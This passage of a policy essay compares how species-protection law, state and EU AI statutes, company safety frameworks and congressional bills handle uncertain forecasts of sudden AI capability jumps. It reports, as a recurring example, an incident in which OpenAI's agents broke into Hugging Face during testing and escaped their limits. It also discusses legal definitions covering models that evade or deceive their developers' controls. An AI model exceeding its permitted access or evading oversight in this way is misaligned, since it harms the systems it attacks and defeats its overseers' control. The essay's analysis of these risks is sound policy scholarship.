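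The data are more useful for showing that officials can expect a jump without knowing which capability will jump. Suppose they track 100 capabilities, each of which jumps on average once in a thousand years, independently of the others. They should expect a jump about once every ten years, although any particular capability has only a 0.1% chance of jumping in a given year. They could be fairly confident of a surprise within a couple of decades but still not meet the species test, which requires them to identify the threat.

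### Why a small yearly risk may never become "likely"

Statisticians describe sudden events with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. If the hazard rate r stays constant, the chance of at least one jump within T years is

P = 1 − exp(−rT)

where exp is the exponential function. At a rate of 10% a year, the chance of a jump passes one half only after 6.9 years. If officials trust their forecasts for two years, the chance they find is 18%, and under a "more likely than not" rule they can't act.

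| Hazard rate | Chance within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Chance passes one half after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 5% | 10% | 22% | 39% | 13.9 years |
| 10% a year | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% | 6.9 years |
| 20% a year | 18% | 33% | 63% | 86% | 3.5 years |
| 35% a year | 30% | 50% | 83% | 97% | 2.0 years |

Waiting doesn't help, because if the hazard rate is constant, officials who repeat the exercise next year will look two years ahead and find 18% again. They could follow the law correctly every year for ten years, and by then there would be a 63% chance that the jump had already happened. A two-year window would be enough only if the hazard rate were about 35% a year.

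A sudden capability jump also doesn't necessarily cause harm. If three jumps in ten led to serious damage, the hazard rate for a damaging jump would be 3% a year, and the chance of at least one would pass one half only after 23 years. Over two years the chance would be about 6%. Under the expected-harm formula, that would still justify the earlier example of a $1 billion regulation that halves a $100 billion loss, where the break-even probability was only 2%.

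A defender of the species test could answer that officials should use a longer window, since a constant rate is as easy to project for seven years as for one. This works well for hazards with long records, such as earthquakes. For AI, officials would have to show that a rate they had guessed would hold for seven years in an industry that changes every few months. The rate might just as well rise. If it started at 10% and doubled every year, the cumulative chance would pass one half by the end of the third year, but officials would also have to defend the doubling.

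The legal scholar Noam Kolt, writing in the Washington University Law Review, argues that regulators tend to neglect this type of harm. He borrows the term "black swan" for an event that is extremely damaging, hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. He says that people overlook such events in many fields, and that conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss anything that seems improbable or is hard to quantify.

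Kolt proposes five principles for regulators. They should aim to anticipate large-scale harm, use several different rules that are unlikely to fail at the same time, favour rules that can expand along with the technology, and keep testing new rules. When they compare costs and benefits, they should give more weight to the worst outcomes.

Under the last proposal, if an official counted the $100 billion disaster as $200 billion, the regulation in the example would be worthwhile at a probability of 1% instead of 2%. The proposal would conflict with the lobster ruling, in which the D.C. Circuit refused to let officials assume the worst under a law that uses the word "likely". A legislature would have to authorise the extra weight and should probably specify how much to add, because an official who can choose any weight can justify almost any rule.

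Part of Kolt's case rests on the claim that larger models can acquire new abilities without warning, which Schaeffer and his co-authors dispute. But Kolt's legal argument doesn't depend on who is right, because smooth progress can also surprise a regulator who was measuring something else.

### What changes while officials decide

Even when a forecast passes the test, turning it into law takes time. The Endangered Species Act gives officials a year to answer a petition and normally another year to turn a proposal into a final rule. AISI calculated that METR's task horizons had recently been doubling every 4.2 months. At four months per doubling, they would double six times during a two-year process, a 64-fold increase.

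If a model could do eight-hour tasks when someone filed the petition, its successors could do 512-hour tasks, or about three months of work, when the rule took effect two years later. If task length instead doubled every eight months, the rate AISI first published for hacking, the increase would be eightfold. Either way, the models in the petition would be obsolete. Tasks 64 times as long don't imply 64 times as much danger, and nobody can be sure the trend will last two years. But officials would be using evidence about one generation of models to decide whether to restrict a much stronger one.

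The agency could add newer test results along the way, but if those results became central to the decision, it would usually have to let the public comment on them. That would take more time, during which developers would release more models. An agency that insisted on a complete and current record might never finish.

The forecast for the bearded seal extended more than eighty years past its listing, so a two-year procedure took up little of the forecast period. The previous section suggested that about a year is a reasonable limit for predicting how capable AI models will be, and the ordinary procedure takes longer than that.

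### Two collapses that species law did not foresee

Species can collapse suddenly too. In February 2006 a caver near Albany, New York, photographed hibernating bats with a white growth on their muzzles. Biologists found bats dying in nearby caves the following winter. A fungus was rousing the bats from hibernation, making them burn the fat they needed to survive until spring. It spread across much of the continent. At hibernation sites in the Northeast, counts of the northern long-eared bat fell by as much as 99%.

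The sunflower sea star, a large predator that lives along the Pacific coast from Alaska to Mexico, also collapsed. A wasting disease appeared in 2013 and killed roughly nine-tenths of the species within about four years. Researchers did not identify a bacterium as the cause until 2025.

| | Northern long-eared bat | Sunflower sea star |
|---|---|---|
| First signs of the disease | February 2006 | June 2013 |
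| Petition to list | January 2010 | August 2021 |
| Proposed listing | October 2013 | March 2023 |
| Final listing | Threatened in April 2015; endangered in November 2022 | Due in March 2024, but the agency missed the deadline |

No interpretation of "foreseeable future" would have protected either species before the diseases arrived. An official who assessed the bat's status in 2005 would have found a common animal and no sign of the fungus in North America. The hypothetical newt was better off because biologists knew that its fungus existed.

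After the diseases struck, the law was slow to protect each species for a different reason. Nobody petitioned to list the sea star until eight years after the outbreak began, so most of that delay came before the legal process started. For the bat, more than five years passed between the petition and the listing, although the Act's deadlines add up to about two. Short statutory deadlines for an AI agency would reduce delays like these only if someone was also watching for the harm and the agency had enough staff to meet the deadlines.

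But by 2015 the disease had destroyed bat colonies in the Northeast and had not yet reached a large part of the bat's range. Although the first outbreak had been unforeseeable, officials could now map the disease's advance from one winter to the next and predict that it would do the same damage elsewhere. They listed the bat as threatened on that basis. In 2020 a federal judge found fault with their reasons for not calling it endangered, and they reclassified it as endangered two years later.

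Forecasts made just after a shock can also be too pessimistic. In 2010, biologists predicted in the journal Science that the disease would wipe out the little brown bat in the northeastern states within 16 years. The species, once among the most common bats in North America, lost most of its population there, but small colonies have survived.

### Which of these devices would suit AI

Forecasting the spread of a harm that has already appeared somewhere would suit AI well. After one company's model makes a jump, officials only have to predict how soon others will have the ability, not whether it is possible. They can use past releases to estimate this. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the Chinese company Z.ai passed that score with GLM-5.1 eight months later. A general index is a rough guide to any single skill, and the first company might also keep a dangerous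 model to itself. Even so, a prediction that rivals will catch up within a year or so would be much easier to defend in court than a prediction of the original jump, although it would not address harm from the first model.

The Fish and Wildlife Service also has a way of preparing for catastrophes it can't predict. When its biologists assess a species, they examine its redundancy, which is how well it could survive a disaster because it lives in several separate places. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance of destroying the newts in any one spring. If the newts live in three springs and the disasters are independent, the chance of losing them all is 2.7%. But if hikers carry the same fungus to all three on their boots, the chance is close to 30%.

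An AI agency could ask the same question about hospitals, banks or power companies. If a thousand hospitals use the same software, an AI system that finds one flaw in it can attack them all. Officials could identify this weakness without forecasting when AI will become capable of exploiting it. Kolt's advice to use rules that are unlikely to fail together applies the same logic to regulation. Such an assessment could justify requiring hospitals to keep backups and separate systems, but because it describes a weakness in the hospitals, it wouldn't show that any particular model is dangerous enough to restrict.

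The emergency power in the Endangered Species Act lets officials list a species immediately, without taking comments first, when an emergency poses "a significant risk to the well-being" of that species. They must publish detailed reasons, and the listing expires after 240 days unless they complete the ordinary process by then.

Officials have seldom used emergency listing, but they have used it for both observed and forecast harm. In August 1989 the Fish and Wildlife Service gave emergency protection to desert tortoises in the Mojave, where a respiratory disease was spreading, and it issued an ordinary listing the next April. In April 2022 it gave emergency protection to the Dixie Valley toad, which lives only in a few spring-fed wetlands in Nevada. A company was building a geothermal power plant nearby, and biologists predicted that pumping would reduce or cool the springs once the plant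 opened. The agency made the listing permanent in December, 239 days after the emergency rule.

It never used this power for the northern long-eared bat or the sunflower sea star, so having an emergency procedure doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. The procedure also doesn't solve the problem of the 18% forecast, because a "significant risk" lets officials skip the usual steps only if the species is endangered or threatened. If an AI law copied the provision exactly, officials could act quickly on a harm that was already likely, but they couldn't act on a jump that was merely possible.

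If its threshold were lower, a temporary order would be the most useful of these devices for AI. Officials could act on a few weeks of test results after a model did something unexpected, but they would have to gather better evidence before the order expired or give up the restriction. At four months per doubling, capabilities would grow about fourfold in 240 days, so the agency would need to start on the permanent rule immediately.

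The duty to publish detailed reasons should also carry over. The Commerce Department published none when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, so the company had little to dispute. A temporary order can also do lasting damage to a developer if the forecast behind it is wrong, because 240 days, the length of the toad's emergency protection, may be most of the time in which a frontier model is worth selling.

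## How AI laws and bills define a risk not yet seen

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but it did not publish the order. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes two legal grounds. The first was the department's power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second was a rule that lets it require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department did not use the rule on weapons of mass destruction, which had seemed the likely basis.

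The word "unacceptable" sets no probability, period or level of damage, so officials decide for themselves what it means. The order still took two frontier models offline within hours, as the legal site Lawfare noted. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing. The department allowed some vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). LawAI called the order a de facto licensing regime and argued that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper framework.

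State legislators who wrote laws specifically for AI described the harm they feared in detail but gave officials no power to stop a model because of it.

### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the statute, the harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would therefore not count, although they would cost $2 billion in total.

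California's statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material". "Foreseeable" probably means what it does in accident law, where a danger is foreseeable if a sensible person would have thought of it, whereas in the species law it limits how far ahead officials may look. "Material" presumably means more than trivial. On that reading, a 2% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic could count as a catastrophic risk under California's statute, although it would fall far short of the species law's test.

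But California's statute leaves the developer to decide whether such a risk exists, rather than requiring an official to do so. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explains how it will respond when a model reaches them. It must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

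If the company breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million cutoff. A company that set its thresholds unreasonably high, published them and followed them would probably comply.

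New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate). The amending bill (New York State Assembly, 2026) copies California's definition almost word for word. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The Act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can add reporting duties without new legislation.

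Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor begin a year later. The firm thinks the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer the same models in all three states and elsewhere.

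Illinois mainly adds an annual audit. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The audit is a useful check on honesty, but it could find that a developer had faithfully followed a bad framework.

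### What New York took out

New York's first version was much stricter. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and could seek up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for any later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, and legislators replaced it in 2026 with the text that has no ban.

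The word "unreasonable" would have let a court weigh the danger against the cost of avoiding it, much as Learned Hand did in the barge case. In the earlier example, the $1 billion precaution was worthwhile at any probability above 2%, so a judge who accepted that arithmetic could have found a 3% risk unreasonable and stopped the release.

The ban would have been weaker against terrorism. If a person used a model to cause the harm, the developer would have been responsible only if that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of what the developer had done. The Future of Privacy Forum described "probable consequence" as the bill's general liability standard, but the text applied it only when another person intervened, so the test would not have applied if an AI agent attacked a hospital by itself.

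The replacement also narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report. The first version required developers to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on a model, if either was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would very likely have met that test.

It is much less clear that the break-in meets California's current definition, which New York copied. Three of its four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to defeat its controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that its agents escaped their limits without deceiving it. Legislators wanted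 early warning, but their definition may not cover this incident, which is the clearest warning so far.

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act puts the burden of proof on developers of the largest models, rather than on officials as the species law does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. A developer can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

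The underlying test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still classifies models this way.

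A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Developers usually know in advance because they book their computing power long before training begins. Once a model is in the category, its developer must test it, reduce any risks found, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

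Stronger measures need more evidence. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets a scientific panel alert the AI Office if the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" to the EU. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and says it has 60 independent experts. "Reason to suspect" is a very low standard of proof, but the panel still has to identify the risk and explain its reasons. A general worry that something unexpected might happen would probably not be enough.

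After an alert, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. Under Article 93, if that evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

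Article 93 requires "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can ask for safeguards, but the clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would also require a withdrawal to be proportionate, as they did with the ban on virginiamycin, so the Commission would need good evidence anyway. It would still have been clearer to put the stricter condition on the harsher measure.

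Before asking a developer for anything, the AI Office can open a dialogue with it, and the Commission can make any safeguards the developer offers legally binding. Officials who forecast harm have to decide how much to rely on a company's promises, and this power partly solves that problem because the company cannot withdraw a promise once it is binding.

### The bills in Congress

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the federal government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable and imminent danger" of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

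Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the companies and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, and no other agency or official could halt one on their own authority. If that rule covers export controls, an order like the one in June would have needed a judge's approval.

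Anthropic said the October draft represented its June proposals, but the two differ on which risks they cover. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) defined catastrophic risk with California's phrase, "foreseeable and material". The framework asked Congress to let the government block or delay deployments that posed such risks, and it listed AI-accelerated AI development as a fourth danger alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Quartz (2026). The October draft, as reported, requires the danger to be imminent and omits AI-accelerated AI development.

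That change of adjective matters because a model with a 3% chance of contributing to an epidemic over the next few years poses a material risk, but it is hard to call the epidemic imminent. Much would depend on how a judge read "imminent". A judge who followed the hazardous waste cases could suspend a model that already gives effective help with a pathogen before a terrorist uses it, while one who borrowed the word's meaning from the law of standing probably could not.

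Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objected that companies could pay their own evaluators. Anthropic's draft bill forbids tying payment to the results. But if companies can choose their evaluator, one who finds few problems may still get more work.

Requiring a judge is easier to defend because it would make the government show its evidence, which the June order never did. But the judge would have to quickly understand test results that specialists dispute.

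Other members of Congress want broader powers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers of advanced models would have to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before deployment or face a fine of $1 million a day, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). This requirement would apply without any forecast that a particular model was dangerous. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, citing the attacks by AI agents.

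The House FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. IAPP's *A view from DC* described an earlier draft of their framework that required independent audits.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill. Newsquawk, relaying a Punchbowl News report, said Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. This account is second-hand, but the objection is consistent with the narrow trigger in Anthropic's own draft.

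Senator Maria Cantwell has also published a framework for frontier AI. Londono (2026) responded to it in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, arguing that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of the three states' requirements. The Associated Press reported in December that lawmakers had not agreed on whether to override state laws.

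Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and favours strict regulation. If they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

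Wiblin thinks incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to keep a working "kill switch" might win that much support, but rules strict enough to slow development would not. He expects Congress to do more only after another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. If he is right, Congress will pass a strong federal law only after harm has been observed, even if a forecast would be enough to trigger the law's requirements.

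| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who judges the risk | What follows | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm | The developer | Published framework, risk summaries and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The developer; a state office can add reporting duties | The same, with faster reports | From 1 January 2027 |
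| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The developer; an auditor checks compliance | The same, plus an annual audit | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, presumption | More than 10^25 training operations | The law presumes the risk and the developer may rebut it | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Serious and substantiated concern" for safeguards | The Commission, after an evaluation | Safeguards; the Commission can also seek withdrawal | In force |
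| Anthropic's draft | "Foreseeable and imminent danger" of mass harm | A federal judge | Suspension of the model | Proposal |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Deployment of an advanced model | The Energy Department | Testing before deployment | Not passed |

### Safeguards unless tests exclude the danger

Some AI companies have set themselves a rule that reverses the burden of proof in the species test. An official who wants to list a species must show that endangerment is likely, whereas a company following a "cannot rule out" standard applies safeguards unless its tests show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Missing data therefore count against listing a species but in favour of applying safeguards to a model.

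In the biology trial with 153 novices, the pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical laboratory task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success. Officials applying the species test would find no danger because the best estimate is well below two, but under the "cannot rule out" standard the company would have to add safeguards because the range extends past two.

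The company could escape that duty by running a larger trial that rules out a doubling, such as one that finds the same average effect with a range from 1.1 to 1.8. That trial would need about a thousand people, because the range shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants. It would be expensive, but the company would have a reason to pay for it. Under the species test, a developer has no such reason, because officials find it harder to act when less is known about its model.

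In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring those protections, but said it could no longer clearly rule that out.

A year later, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5, a document describing the model's tests and risks, that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. That judgment may well be correct, but outsiders have to trust the company to distinguish considerable help with existing weapons from dangerous help with new ones.

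OpenAI applied the standard to hacking. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. It paused internal work on the model wherever the work did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model.

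In this case, doubt led to precautions more than three weeks before confirmation, which is how the standard should work. But this is only one case, and OpenAI made both the initial judgment of doubt and the later confirmation. OpenAI still began releasing Astra two days after the finding, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

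The standard is much harder to apply if "rule out" means complete certainty, because no test can prove that a model will never do something. A workable rule has to specify which ability the developer must rule out and with how much confidence. The rule will also cover more models as the tests become too easy for them. Eventually developers won't be able to rule out danger for any frontier model, and the standard will require safeguards on all of them.

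Companies can also change their own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A legislature could make the reversed burden of proof binding, as the EU has done for models above its compute threshold. American officials could not adopt it under a statute that uses the word "likely", at least if courts followed the lobster ruling.

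### Four kinds of trigger and a sudden jump

These laws, bills and company rules use four kinds of trigger. They may require officials or developers to forecast a harm, measure what a model can do, rely on a proxy such as training compute, or show that harm is imminent. A sudden jump in capability affects each trigger differently.

| Trigger | Example | After a sudden jump | False alarms | How a developer could avoid it |
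|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of harm | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Too late if harm must be likely; possibly in time if a small chance is enough | Many if the required chance is low | Assume that safeguards will work and few people will attack |
| Measured capability | OpenAI's Critical level | In time if someone tests the right skill early enough | Models that do well only in tests | Use weak tests or set high thresholds |
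| Proxy | 10^25 or 10^26 training operations | Already in effect for large models; absent for small ones | Every large but harmless model | Train a small model on a large one's answers |
| Imminence | Anthropic's draft bill | Often too late | Few | Delay or withhold evidence of danger |

Of these triggers, only a compute threshold reliably applies before a jump in capability. If the next model trained with more than 10^26 operations is far better at hacking than anyone expected, its developer will already have to assess and report its risks. Most models above the threshold may be harmless, but a false alarm does little harm when the duty is mainly to test and publish.

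A threshold based on training computation doesn't account for gains that require no more training, such as those from the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Better methods also make a fixed threshold less useful over time. If they halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. A small company could then build a dangerous model without crossing the American threshold.

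The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the EU's threshold over time and adding measures of capability. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Developers can also avoid the threshold through distillation, training a small model on a larger one's answers. New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models if the computation for them cost more than $5 million. The amended text has no such clause, and neither does California's. Both texts count later training of an existing model, but they don't mention the computation used to train a separate teacher model.

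A capability test tracks the danger more closely, because it can detect a jump in ability whatever the cause. But it works only if someone tests the right skill with good enough tools. For example, GPT-5.5 scored unremarkably on Epoch AI's general index while it was well ahead of the trend on hacking.

Testing just before release can also be too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a law requiring a test before deployment would not have prevented the break-in. Tests of the most capable models need safeguards too. The states' laws sensibly require large developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use, but the developer again decides what is safe enough.

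LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* recommends using compute as an initial filter and capability evaluations as a complement. This combination works quite well when a large model's capabilities jump, because the compute threshold determines in advance which models to test and the tests then show what changed, but it misses a similar jump in a small model that falls below the threshold and is not otherwise tested.

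How useful a forecast of harm is under a law depends almost entirely on the probability the law requires. An 18% chance of a damaging jump within two years can't count as "likely", but it could easily count as "material". A low threshold, however, might cover almost any frontier model, and developers could easily get under it by changing their assumptions. A developer that assumes its safeguards will stop 99% of attackers will report a tenth of the risk reported by one that assumes 90%, even with the same model and test results.

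Requiring a risk to be imminent produces the fewest false alarms, but it is the least useful standard against a fast attack. According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who learned of the danger that day would have had until 23 July to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have gone to court. The first attack would already have been over, though a judge could still have prevented a second.

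## The cost of acting too early and of waiting too long

An official with an uncertain forecast can make the mistake of restricting something that would have hurt nobody, or of waiting until the harm has happened. Requiring a higher probability of harm before acting makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common, and only better evidence reduces both.

### Reasons to wait

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies by default and governments deal with problems as they appear. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, explains that under this approach the government would only enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards.

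One argument for waiting is that the victims of too much regulation are hard to see. Someone injured by a dangerous product can complain to a newspaper, but a patient never learns about a cure that nobody developed. Winter and Bullock think regulation made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and that the resulting air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. Their estimate relies on a guess about how many reactors companies would have built under looser rules, though air pollution does kill people.

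Winter and Bullock also point out that almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons and wait to see what happened. Thierer accepts early intervention when there is a compelling case that a technology will do serious harm. He therefore disagrees with supporters of early action mostly about what makes a case compelling. If only observed harm counts as evidence, regulators following his exception would act too late in an epidemic.

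In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They would rather make society resilient than restrict models. For example, software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them, and those repairs also stop human hackers. Resilience helps even if forecasters are wrong about which model will become dangerous.

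But resilience takes time to build, and attackers can use a new model the day it comes out, however slowly ordinary businesses adopt it. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so nobody had adopted them.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the probability of a disaster from human-level AI can't be meaningfully estimated, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* as an example of the view they oppose. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 12%, but a weaker reason to do nothing. An official who does nothing is also guessing at the probability, because inaction makes sense only if it is low enough to ignore.

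In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because both inaction and precautions create risks. He argued that people miss this because they notice only the risks that frighten them.

Banning the release of an AI model can do more harm than it prevents, even if the forecast of harm is correct. Winter and Bullock cite reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Suppose that releasing such a model to everyone would lead to attacks costing $3 billion but would help defenders prevent $5 billion of other damage. A ban would then leave society $2 billion worse off.

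Sunstein argued against counting the risks on only one side. His argument still allows precautions, and he supported strong ones against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In the example, a company could give the model to software makers first, which might preserve much of the $5 billion benefit and avoid much of the $3 billion harm.

The worry about arbitrary power is harder to answer. Officials can more easily act for reasons they don't admit when a law lets them rely on vaguer forecasts. Anthropic's disputes with the Commerce Department and the War Department both raised this concern. Winter and Bullock cite the War Department dispute to explain why they don't propose wider emergency powers, although they concede that a government might need them in a real emergency.

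Published reasons, court review and expiry dates would make abuse harder, but the first two also slow officials down. Officials are not always eager to restrict AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports by AI committees in 18 American states and found that the reports emphasised benefits over risks and usually discussed risks only briefly. An official can also abuse a vague standard to spare a favoured company.

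### Reasons to act before the evidence is complete

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. When a technology is new, a government can easily change how the technology develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the government knows, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

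Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, find this pattern in the history of the internet. Its designers built it for a small group of trusted users, although researchers were calling for better computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student released a program intended to count the connected machines, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted the student, but the network's weaknesses remained.

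Winter and Bullock draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better than a 1992 law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. Both lessons may be correct. Stricter security rules in the 1970s might have prevented enormous losses or made the network too cumbersome to spread.

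Collingridge recommended choices that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong, rather than early restrictions on everything. Waiting to regulate AI is therefore more dangerous with some models than with others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies.

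The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described a similar problem as an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, especially if AI capabilities make a sudden leap. The dilemma is not in itself a reason to act early. It is usually reasonable to wait three months for a test that would settle the question, but not to wait for an epidemic to settle it.

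California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, partly because he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do. In the resulting report, Bommasani and colleagues endorse no particular bill, but they argue that observed harm is not the only valid evidence. They also accept modelling, simulation, comparison with earlier technologies, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They note that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without seeing one explode.

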